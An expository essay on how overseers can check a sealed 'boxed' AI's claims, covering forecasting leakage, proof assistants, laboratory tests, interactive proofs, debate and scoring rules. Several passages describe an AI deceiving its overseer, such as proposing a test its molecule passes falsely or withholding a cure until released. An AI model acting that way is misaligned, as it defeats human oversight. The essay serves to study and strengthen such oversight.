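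The problem is far worse when researchers test a current model on events that were already over when its training ended. The simplest remedy would be to tell the model to ignore what it knows. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, with nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. 201 of the questions had resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs and 276 after the latest. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. They graded the answers by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

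If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both groups of questions. It closed only 48% of the gap. For business questions it closed 91%, but for politics only 33%, perhaps because training data contain so much about elections. Reading the models' reasoning didn't expose the problem. Among models trained to reason, 98.8% of the written reasoning contained no forbidden information, yet their scores still differed by 0.097 between the two groups of questions, compared with 0.067 for the other models.

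To check whether the later questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions, all from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September, scored 0.204. On questions whose answers neither model could have read, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1. To box an AI, an overseer therefore has to keep the information out of its data, because asking a well-informed AI to forget doesn't work.

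### Measuring the leak

Backtesting means testing a forecaster on events that are already over. The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on questions that resolved after. If it does much better on the earlier ones, it presumably learned the answers in training. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this comparison can mislead. The study tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the answers could not have been in their training data. It then split each model's questions by date. Four of the five models still did better on the earlier half, with gaps of up to 0.061 in Brier score after adjusting for how well a human crowd had done. The models' knowledge was less out of date for the earlier questions because those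 were closer to the cutoff.

Zhang and Stadie prove that a backtest's scores alone can't show whether a model benefited from fresh knowledge, which is a legitimate advantage, or from leaked answers. They offer two ways around this. One is to look for a sudden change in scores at the data cutoff, since background knowledge should go stale gradually, while memory of outcomes ends at the cutoff. The other is to subtract the change in scores of a similar model that can't have seen the answers.

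Researchers tested these methods by deliberately leaking outcomes into a model's training data. They trained two copies of the same model on text that was identical except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions and the other's had those outcomes removed. The leak improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01 on questions with one planted document and by 0.063 on questions with 64. On questions with no planted document, the two copies did about equally well. The methods found a jump in the first copy at the right date and no notable jump in the second.

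A little leakage can improve a score a lot. Suppose a model would give an event a 30% chance without any leak, and the event happens. Its Brier score would be 0.7², or 0.49. If a faint memory of the event moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, the score drops to 0.35², or about 0.12, which is three-quarters lower. In general, a leak that moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome multiplies the error by (1 − w) and the score by (1 − w)².

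Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage when they applied their methods to real models. A comparison of GPT-5.5 with forecasts that older OpenAI models had made in real time showed a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025. A comparison with other companies' models showed no clear jump for GPT-5.5 or three other leading models, but it could have missed leaks smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11.

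Their warning also applies to the two models that Li and colleagues compared. Some of DeepSeek's lead may have come from fresher background knowledge rather than remembered outcomes. This hardly affects the conclusion about instructions, because a model that had really limited itself to what was known in January 2023 would have used neither.

### Forecasts with and without search

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by using events that happen after the models' release. They can compare a model's closed-book forecasts, made without search or any other fresh data, with its forecasts when it can read the news. Only the closed-book forecasts resemble those of a boxed AI. The model's score with access to news shows how much better a boxed AI could forecast if it were connected.

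Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, made this comparison in September 2026. They took 150 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, prediction markets where people bet on future events. While the questions were open, they recorded what four search services returned about each one every two days. Once the outcomes were known, they gave the models either the question alone or the question with the recorded search results. The forecasts came late, but all four models in the main comparison were released before the questions were collected, so they couldn't have trained on the answers. These are the Brier scores for the 144 questions that had settled, with the results of one search service, Tavily:

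| Forecaster | Closed-book | With search results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.260 | 0.217 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.279 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.300 | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.258 | 0.220 |

Without search, no model beat the score of 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. Gemini scored about 0.30, which is what someone would average by calling fair coin tosses with 72% confidence. It was much more confident than its knowledge justified, but an overseer could not have told this from any single answer. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model, also failed to beat 0.25, scoring 0.266 without search. Search improved every model's score, though for Claude and DeepSeek the improvement could have been chance.

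The questions were unusually hard for a model without news. Tao and colleagues left out any that the market priced below 10% or above 90%, which removed most of those that background knowledge could settle. The closed-book models would surely have done much better on questions such as whether a stable country's constitution would survive the month. The test shows that old knowledge adds little on short-term questions where even people following the news are unsure.

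Closed-book models had a better chance with football. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup before kickoff. Each forecast's score is the sum of the squared errors in its probabilities for a win by either side and a draw, so scores run from 0 (best) to 2 and aren't comparable with those above. Giving each result a one-third chance scores 0.667. In forecasts made a day before each match, the models averaged 0.535 closed-book and 0.512 with search.

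The closed-book models did well because the strength of national teams changes slowly, so old results remain useful. The questions also gave them some help by naming the teams and the stage of the tournament. A model told that a team is playing in a semi-final can infer that the team has been winning.

Search may help more than the small difference suggests, because the models didn't always use it. Schröder and colleagues could observe a search in only 84.5% of the forecasts where it was available, and for one model in fewer than half.

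### People, and the passage of time

People still did better on the market questions. In Tao and colleagues' test, the market price scored 0.176, better than every model, even when the models had search results. They attribute the gap mostly to missing information. In the cases where models trailed the market most, public facts absent from the search results accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as facts the models had misread. For one album, every search service returned forecasts of at most 46,000 sales in the first week, while the market price implied near certainty of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. A boxed AI would not have had even the misleading forecasts unless its overseer supplied them.

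In the football test, the best model with search scored 0.497 two hours before kickoff, matching the bookmakers' 0.498. But models with search mentioned betting odds in their explanations far more often than models without it, so that score may come partly from reading the bookmakers' odds. The closed-book average of 0.535 is a better guide to what a boxed AI could do, and it closes about four-fifths of the gap between blind guessing and the bookmakers.

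Older results are harder to compare because the questions were different and the models have since been replaced. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists scores from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting models, where lower scores are better. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, scored 0.096, and the general public scored 0.121. The best language models of the time scored 0.136, or 0.122 when they could see a human crowd's forecast. All of these are well below the market's 0.176, which came from a different set of questions.

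Forecasts in these tests barely improved as events got closer, though forecasts usually do. Between the opening of each stage of the World Cup and two hours before kickoff, the score with search improved by less than 0.01, and the closed-book score hardly changed. Tao and colleagues' models didn't improve as events approached either, even though new search results kept arriving.

For a boxed AI, the time between its cutoff and the event matters more than the time between its guess and the event, because waiting until the day before a match doesn't help if no news comes in. In the best evidence on this, four of Zhang and Stadie's five models did worse, relative to the human crowd, on questions that resolved longer after their cutoffs. Talkie's rising surprise may reflect the same decline over decades, but changes in vocabulary make it impossible to tell how much of the rise comes from that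 decline.

Scores from searches of past news need particular caution. After 60 of their questions had settled, Tao and colleagues repeated their searches and asked the search services to return only pages from before a set date. One service, Exa, still returned pages that revealed the outcome for 92% of the questions, and often these pages had no date. Using Exa's results, Gemini scored 0.080, far better than the market had scored while the questions were open.

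In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) added a second safeguard to their tests on past questions by having another model read each search result and remove anything that seemed to come from after the set date. An audit found leakage in only 1.37% of what remained. This makes backtests of connected systems more trustworthy, but the scores still include the benefit of search, which a boxed AI doesn't have.

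### What day it is, and whether the surroundings are real

A sealed AI also has to guess facts about its own situation, including today's date. It shouldn't assume that today is the last day in its data. GPT-5.5's cutoff is December 2025, and Schröder and colleagues used it to forecast matches in June and July 2026. If it had assumed that no time had passed, it would have been about half a year behind. Its prompts included the date and time of each match, so it didn't have to guess.

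An AI guessing at events after its data ends should allow for the time developers take to release a model and the time people go on using it. It may also be unsure when its data ends. Ma and colleagues treat the cutoffs developers publish as approximations, because a model's knowledge can stop at different times for different subjects.

Models also make mistakes about the dates of things they read. In Tao and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 5 mistook undated pages about a team's win in 2018 for pages about the match it was supposed to forecast. Willison asked Talkie for an SVG picture of a pelican riding a bicycle. SVG is a computer image format from around 2000, but Talkie replied that someone had generated such a picture in 1860. It invented a date in its own past for something unfamiliar, rather than saying that it didn't recognise the term.

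An AI could make the opposite mistake and reject true news because its data don't mention it. An event in June would be missing from the data whether or not it happened, so its absence is no evidence either way. Suppose the overseer tells the AI that the minister in the earlier example has resigned, which the AI gives a 7% chance based on its data. If overseers report a resignation in 90% of cases where there has been one and in 1% where there hasn't, the report multiplies the odds by 90, and the chance rises to about 87%. The AI should then believe the report, even though its best guess from the data was that she hadn't resigned.

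A boxed AI would have some reason to doubt that its surroundings are real, because researchers do mislead models about this. Tao and colleagues gave their models old search results and presented the questions as still open, although every question they scored had already been resolved. The search results were genuine, so a model could not have used them to tell that the test was a replay. If an AI would receive exactly the same messages in a test and in real use, it can only judge which it is in from how often developers test systems like it. A confident claim that its surroundings are real, or that they are simulated, would overstate what it knows.

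The overseer can check the date on a calendar and can usually find out whether a system is real by inspecting what it is connected to. If the AI's advice depends on the date or on whether an action would affect real people, the overseer should supply those facts and ask for the advice again.

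## Which claims can be checked, and by what means

An overseer can sort a boxed AI's claims by what it would take to check them. Some need only a calculation or a proof, and others need a test of an object the AI has designed. The overseer can check many claims about the present by looking, and claims about the future by waiting. The overseer can't check the rest, or can't check them safely. The table lists the four messages from the sealed AI in this order and adds the earlier example of the minister as a claim to check by looking.

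| Check | Example | What the overseer must trust besides the AI | What a passed check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation or proof | Two numbers are the prime factors of a larger one | A computer and the program that checks the proof | Whether the proven statement is the one the overseer meant |
| Testing an object or design | A molecule blocks a virus | The laboratory, its sample and the choice of test | Effects that nobody tested for |
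| Looking | A minister is still in office | Records, instruments or witnesses | Changes since the date of the record |
| Waiting | A bank will fail within a year | Whoever reports the outcome | Whether the AI had good grounds or was lucky |
| None available | The AI will stop a pandemic once connected | Nothing can stand in for the AI's word | Everything |

One message can contain several kinds of claim, as the pandemic message does, so the overseer should separate them before checking them. A claim can also move up the table as instruments improve. For example, nobody could check a description of the far side of the Moon until a Soviet probe photographed it in 1959.

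### Calculation and proof

An overseer can check a mathematical claim equally well whether or not the AI is boxed. For example, if the AI gives the factors of a number, the overseer can multiply them. The usual test for primes involves chance. A number that isn't prime passes each round at most a quarter of the time, so its chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a trillion, as long as the overseer's own computer makes the random choices.

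Most mathematical claims need a longer argument, and a human reader can miss a gap in it. In February 2026 OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether such arguments are correct without expert review. OpenAI was confident about one attempt that turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

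A proof assistant is a program that accepts a step only if it follows from a fixed set of axioms. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, suggested combining such programs with algebra software as a step towards safe oracle AIs for mathematics. They feared that an AI could otherwise exploit flaws in the software to give answers that are hard to verify. At the time, writing a proof for a proof assistant was often harder than doing the most rigorous ordinary mathematics. AI models can now do much of that work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, its model found the solution in about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

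An overseer who uses a proof assistant still has to trust the small program at its core, the axioms and the computer. But the AI made none of these, and they are the same for every proof, so people can examine them once, without time pressure.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% have a complete Lean proof. The other results have only a written argument. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), OpenAI warned that some of the unverified results could contain errors.

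A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. It also revised 14 others. A proof assistant rejects a step that depends on a wrong sign, but a tired referee can easily miss the error.

One of the machine-checked results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The model produced a 199-page purported proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Readers can check the claim without following those pages. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, and that someone outside OpenAI has repeated the machine check. Another paper is about whether any algorithm can tell, for every equation of a certain kind, if it has a solution in fractions. That 62-page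 paper depends on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote.

Experts can't quickly make up for missing machine checks. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 manuscripts in his field and found that seven were relevant and only one was formally verified. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but worries about those without Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The article also cites Melissa Lee of Monash University, whose colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

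People also need to see a proof to check it. On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company kept the 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with them. Until the committee releases the proof, nobody else can check it.

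### Proving the wrong statement

A machine check shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but the statement may not mean what the overseer thinks it does. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Suppose the overseer asks for a proof that a bank's software never lets customers overdraw their accounts, and the AI writes the balances as natural numbers. The proof succeeds at once because no natural number is below zero, but customers can still withdraw money they don't have.

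Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found a related fault in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, whose Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs, in which case no machine has checked the one in the paper.

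A second AI may not notice such mistakes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that models trained on similar data tend to fail in the same places. He is writing about software security, but his formula applies to any pair of a maker and a checker. Let b be the chance that the maker gets a given task wrong, and t the chance that the checker misses the error. If the two fail independently on any given task, the share of tasks with an uncaught error is

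average of (b × t) = (average of b) × (average of t) + covariance of b and t

The covariance measures how far the same tasks are hard for both. If each fails on 10% of tasks and their failures are independent, 1% of tasks end with an uncaught error. If both always fail on the same tasks, the checker catches nothing and 10% end with an uncaught error. Ghanem expects proof assistants to avoid this problem for the faults they cover, because they don't learn from data. But he would have people decide what to prove, since no check of the product would catch an error in the specification.

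A correct proof also doesn't show how the AI found it or whether the result is new. OpenAI says that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland recommends treating such claims as unverified until other people can run the model. Scientific American reports that a theorem by another OpenAI model, Astra, was less novel than it first appeared, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Whether a theorem is new depends on what people have already published, so a boxed AI with an old library can be wrong about novelty even when its proof is correct.

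### Testing, looking and waiting

An overseer who tests the AI's molecule should choose the test without the AI's help, since a dishonest AI could suggest one that the molecule will pass for the wrong reason. In the earlier example, a pass raised the chance that the molecule works from 1% to 15%. Passing a second, equally good test that useless molecules pass for different reasons would raise it to about 77%. Repeating the same test might add almost nothing. If the test measures light, for example, a molecule that glows by itself will pass every time.

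A trial can miss rare harms from a drug that works. If the drug kills one patient in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that it kills nobody in a trial of 1,000 patients. Tests of computer code have the same weakness, because a program can behave well on every input the testers try and still fail on another.

Looking up a claim in a record usually takes less effort, but the record has to be independent of the AI. If a journalist relied on the same AI to find out whether the minister was still in office, the newspaper report adds no evidence beyond the AI's own claim. The overseer also has to check the record's date, because Monday's parliamentary record doesn't rule out a resignation on Tuesday.

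Before waiting to see whether the forecast about the bank comes true, the overseer should define failure, including whether a government rescue during the year would count. One outcome is also a poor test of a probability. If the AI gave a 30% chance of failure, neither the bank's survival nor its collapse would refute the forecast, so overseers have to grade forecasts over many questions.

Waiting can't settle the earlier claim about an epidemic without a vaccination campaign, and the only way to check the promise to stop the pandemic is to connect the AI to the outside world.

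### Why a proof can't settle a claim about the world

A proof assistant can check a boxed AI's proofs, but it can't fully replace the laboratory, because a proof about the world needs at least one premise that somebody has measured. Suppose the AI proves that less than 2% of a drug remains in the blood after 24 hours, starting from the premise that the body removes half of the drug every four hours. Six halvings leave 1/64 of it, or about 1.6%. But in a patient whose body takes 12 hours to remove half, 25% remains. The arithmetic is right in both cases, and only a blood test can show how quickly a particular patient's body removes the drug.

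The proof still saves work, because the overseer can measure how fast the drug leaves the blood in the first few hours instead of waiting a whole day for each patient. Computer scientists have studied mathematically how much an AI can reduce the number of measurements.

The starting point is interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier by exchanging messages. The verifier should nearly always accept a true claim from an honest prover and reject a false one, however the prover cheats.

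A boxed AI could take part in such a proof by text. Suppose it claims that two large network diagrams show different networks, not one network with its points renamed. The overseer secretly tosses a coin to pick a diagram, renames its points at random, shows the AI the result and asks which diagram it came from. If the networks are different, an AI with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same, the renamed copy could have come from either diagram, so the AI can only guess, and its chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. The overseer never has to compare the networks, and neither side needs any information from outside the box.

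### Checks that need an outside source

The claim about the molecule is different, because the overseer can't check it without a laboratory. Researchers describe such a check as a computation that consults an outside source, which could also be a database, the web or a doctor's judgement. (They call the source an "oracle", but it has nothing to do with an oracle AI.) Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, write the claim as

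Dᶠ(x) = 1

Here x is the AI's answer, f is the outside source, and D is a procedure that queries f and returns 1 if it accepts x. For the molecule, D might run 1,000 laboratory tests and accept only if it passes all of them. The overseer wants to verify the claim in much less time and with far fewer tests than D requires.

No fast method of checking works for every outside source. Chiesa and colleagues cite a 2025 result that rules one out for a source with random answers, where no answer gives any hint about another. Suppose a molecule fails exactly one of 1,000 tests. An overseer who picks ten tests at random has only a 1% chance of including that one, and the AI's explanations can't replace the missing result. Real laboratory results are not random, since similar molecules often behave alike, so the theorem doesn't mean that every drug needs every test. But any fast method needs some further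 assumption.

Debate assumes that one of two competing AIs is honest. If its opponent claims that the molecule passes all 1,000 tests, the honest AI can name the one the molecule fails, say number 617, and the overseer only has to run that test. Chiesa and colleagues consider the honesty assumption strong, and having an honest debater helps much less if both AIs are boxed. The theory lets both debaters consult the source, but boxed AIs have no laboratory, so the honest one can at best name the test it thinks the molecule is most likely to fail. If both AIs learned chemistry from the same library, they might both fail to suspect number 617.

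The overseer can also manage with a few tests if the conclusion would survive some wrong answers. Suppose the AI says that the molecule blocks 600 of 1,000 strains of the virus, and concludes that it blocks at least half. The conclusion is false only if more than 100 of the stated results are wrong. In that case, an overseer who repeats 50 tests chosen at random will find at least one wrong result with a probability of at least

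1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

This method suits a boxed AI better than debate does, because the AI can predict the 1,000 results from what it knows of chemistry and doesn't have to get them all right. The overseer would then repeat more than 50 tests to tell a few honest mistakes from more than a hundred errors. But the method is useless for checking a claim that the molecule passes every safety test, because a single wrong answer makes that claim false.

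Chiesa and colleagues rely instead on a source that signs its answers. The laboratory adds a digital signature to each result. This is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with a public key. An AI that has 1,000 signed results can quickly convince the overseer that the molecule passed all the tests, and it can't invent any of the results. The overseer has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results and to keep its key secret.

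For a boxed AI, somebody has to run all 1,000 tests and bring the signed results into the box. The signatures don't reduce the laboratory work, but with them the overseer doesn't have to repeat the AI's whole analysis to check it. They also give the AI a partial check on the overseer, because an AI with the laboratory's genuine public key can tell whether the overseer has altered the results.

Chiesa and colleagues mainly study whether a company can show a partner that its molecule passes the tests without revealing the molecule's structure. They prove that in general this is impossible, again for a source with random answers, even if the partner has plenty of time. A company with no working molecule could pick one at random and behave as if it had passed every test. To catch this, the partner has to ask the laboratory about that particular molecule, which it can't do without knowing the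 structure. If the laboratory signs its results, the company can prove that the molecule passed while hiding its structure from everyone except the laboratory.

A boxed AI that claims to have a cure, but will reveal it only after being released, is in the same position as the company. It can't expect the overseer to believe the claim before a laboratory has examined the molecule.

### Which questions to ask

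The overseer can avoid many of these difficulties by choosing the questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advise people to prefer questions whose answers they can understand and check independently, and whose effects they can reverse. A new variety of wheat could meet all three conditions. A farmer can sow one enclosed field and destroy the crop if it fails, and a geneticist can read the changes to the plant. An insect designed to spread a gene through every wild population would be much riskier, even if it did well in a laboratory, because nobody could recapture the insects after their release.

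People want an adviser more intelligent than themselves mainly for questions they can't answer. The advice still allows some of these questions, because an answer can be very hard to find but easy to check. Before OpenAI released the proof, mathematicians had been unable to rule out zeros of the zeta function in any strip of fixed width, yet a computer can check the proof. Anyone who wants factors, proofs or molecules from a superintelligent AI can follow the advice and still get answers that no human could have found.

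The conditions also don't have to matter equally. For the zeta function, people need to understand the nine-line statement but not the 199 pages, because the machine check covers the rest. For a molecule or a program, understanding matters more, since it may reveal a danger that the tests miss. If a mistake would do little harm, the overseer can sometimes act without a check. Ghanem's criteria for how far to let an AI act alone include reversibility, verifiability, the consequences of an error and the time available. If the AI warns at midnight that a dam will break by morning, engineers may not finish inspecting it in time. The overseer can still evacuate the valley, because a false alarm would only mean that residents spent a night in a school hall unnecessarily.

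The objection is much stronger for one-time, irreversible decisions whose results take decades to appear, such as whether to make heritable changes to human genes. An overseer would badly want better judgement than any human has, but couldn't tell a wise answer from a clever mistake. Rejecting the AI's answer would mean losing a good one if the AI is both honest and right, while accepting answers that can't be checked would mean accepting bad ones along with the good.

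The overseer can keep some of the benefit by dividing the question into parts that can be tested. For example, the AI can predict what a particular gene does in mice, and a laboratory can test the prediction. People would still have to combine the results into a decision, and they may do it worse than the AI would have.

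## Forecasts, which are checked by waiting

A single outcome can't show whether a 30% chance of the bank failing was a good forecast, so the overseer needs the outcomes of many forecasts and a rule for scoring them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the gold standard for evaluating a forecaster as asking about events that haven't happened yet, waiting, and then scoring the answers. This can take months or years, and it doesn't work for some forecasts.

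### Calibration and the Brier score

If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events it gives about a 70% chance should happen, and likewise for every other probability. To measure the AI's calibration, the overseer groups its forecasts by stated probability and counts how many events in each group happened.

A well-calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in a hundred succeeds, but nobody learns who is more likely to be chosen. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom becomes pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. These forecasts are much more informative but less well calibrated, because one in five of the favourites succeeded instead of one in ten.

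The Brier score, where lower is better, puts these two forecasters in the right order, at 0.0099 for the first and 0.0085 for the second. For a stated probability p, it is (p − outcome)², with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. If the event's true chance is t, the expected score is

t(1 − p)² + (1 − t)p² = t(1 − t) + (p − t)²

The first term on the right comes from the event's unpredictability, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is the penalty for stating a probability other than the true one. If the true chance is 70%, an AI that says 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. An AI that says 90% adds 0.2² to that and gets 0.25.

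The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Some rules that look just as sensible are not proper. If the overseer used the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome instead of its square, an AI that says 70% for the same event would expect a score of 0.42, while one that says 100% would expect a better score, 0.30. Counting how often the AI was on the right side of 50% has a similar fault, because a forecast of 51% counts for as much as one of 99%.

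Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, give a recipe for proper scoring rules. Take any smooth curve g that bends upwards everywhere. If the AI answers o and the true value turns out to be F, its score (this time higher is better) is

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o)

where g′(o) is the slope of the curve at o. Draw the straight line that touches the curve at o. The AI's expected score is the height of that line at the expected value of F. The line lies below the curve everywhere except where it touches, so the AI does best by answering with the expected value itself. With g(o) = o², the rule is the Brier score with its sign reversed, plus a term that the AI can't influence.

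### How many outcomes a verdict needs

Suppose the AI gives a 70% chance to each of 50 unrelated events, and a sceptic claims that such events happen only half the time. About 35 should happen if the AI is right, and about 25 if the sceptic is right. The overseer could decide to believe the AI if at least 31 happen. The AI would then pass about 92% of the time if it is right, and about 6% of the time if the sceptic is right.

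Statisticians often accept a 5% risk of passing a bad forecaster and ask for a 90% chance of passing a good one. If a is the rate the overseer wants to rule out and b is the rate the AI claims, the number of outcomes needed is roughly

n ≈ [(1.645 × √(a(1 − a)) + 1.282 × √(b(1 − b))) ÷ (b − a)]²

For 50% and 70% this gives about 50 outcomes. For 1% and 2% it gives about 1,200, because the rates are so close together and the events so rare. An AI that issued one 2% warning a week would need 23 years to collect that many outcomes. By then the overseer would have lived through about 24 disasters if the AI was right and 12 if the true rate was 1%.

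Warnings of rare disasters are almost impossible to grade. Someone deciding whether to strengthen a dam may care a great deal whether its chance of breaking is 1% or 2%, but the expected Brier scores of the two forecasts differ by only 0.0001. A different scoring rule wouldn't remove the difficulty, because if every forecast states the same probability, the number of disasters is the only evidence about the true rate that the outcomes provide.

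An average Brier score can also hide skill at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about coin-toss events and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who answers every rare-event question perfectly, but has no special knowledge of the others, scores about 0.125. One who has no special knowledge of the rare events, but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin-toss questions, scores about 0.1 and so looks better.

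Errors in recording outcomes make this worse. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% in one project that used an AI search service to look up how questions had turned out. If 1% of the records are wrong, a disaster that never happens will be recorded as happening 1% of the time.

All these numbers hold only if the outcomes are independent. If 50 political forecasts depend on the same election, the overseer learns little more from the results than who won. Suppose the election is a toss-up and decides every question. An honest AI says 50% each time and scores 0.25. An AI that assumes one party will win scores 0 or 1, which is worse on average, but half the time it will beat every honest competitor. An overseer who tests several AIs and keeps the one with the best score may be choosing one that gambled and got lucky. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several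 separate periods, so that no single event decides the result.

### Checks that need no outcome

Some mistakes in forecasts can be found before the outcome is known, because the probabilities of related events have to be consistent. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives the example of bitcoin's price at the end of 2026. The chance that the price is above $200,000 can't be lower than the chance that it is above $220,000.

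The AI would lose money if it had to bet on inconsistent probabilities. Suppose it gives the bank a 60% chance of failing and a 50% chance of surviving. A gambler could sell it a ticket on each outcome, for 60 cents and 50 cents, collect $1.10, and pay out $1 whatever happened. Philosophers call such bets a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is consistent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Researchers can therefore use the gambler's guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency.

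Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) found in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that GPT-4 sometimes forecast that a sports record would get worse over time, which is impossible. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested a range of models with ten kinds of check. They counted an inconsistency as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election. On questions from forecasting sites, o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed 58% of the checks that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

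They also compared each model's inconsistency with its Brier score once the outcomes were known. The most informative check used conditional probabilities:

P(A) × P(B if A happens) = P(A and B)

On questions from forecasting sites, the size of the violations correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score, where 1 is a perfect match. On questions made from news articles, the correlation was 0.71. The simpler check on an event and its opposite did much worse, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters, and they accept that the correlation may be partly due to better models doing better at both tasks.

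In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related events concerning a stock's return the next day, each in a separate session. One model gave about 40% to a small fall, 38% to a small rise and 82% to one or the other. The average guaranteed profit from betting against a model's inconsistent probabilities ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, though the more consistent models tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.91).

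How the overseer asks questions greatly affects how consistent the answers are. When Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions at once, the inconsistency almost disappeared, but it rose when the person asking mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. An overseer who wants a demanding test should therefore put related questions to separate copies of the AI that can't see each other's answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) also treats consistency within a single conversation as a weaker requirement than consistency across separate ones.

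These checks suit a boxed AI because the overseer can apply them to events decades away. Andrews and Sarkar tried their method on stock returns two, five and ten years ahead, and found guaranteed profits of 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar. But a consistent forecaster can still be wrong about everything, as in their example of one who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question also passes several of Paleka and colleagues' checks. A boxed AI that gives the minister a 93% chance of still being in office can make all its related answers fit that figure, even though she resigned in May.

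When a check fails, at least one of the answers is wrong, but the check doesn't show which. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Changing both figures to 45% makes them consistent. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, the change improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the change makes it worse.

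Forcing a model to be consistent therefore doesn't always make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to pass a particular check, it did better on that check but didn't reliably forecast better. Yuan and colleagues tried to repair the forecasts of GPT-5.1, which could search the news. A language model not trained for the task made the forecasts fully consistent but less accurate, raising the Brier score by 4%. They had more success when they trained a model to read the reasoning behind the related forecasts before revising them. This model cut measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90% and the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score fell by only 2.7%.

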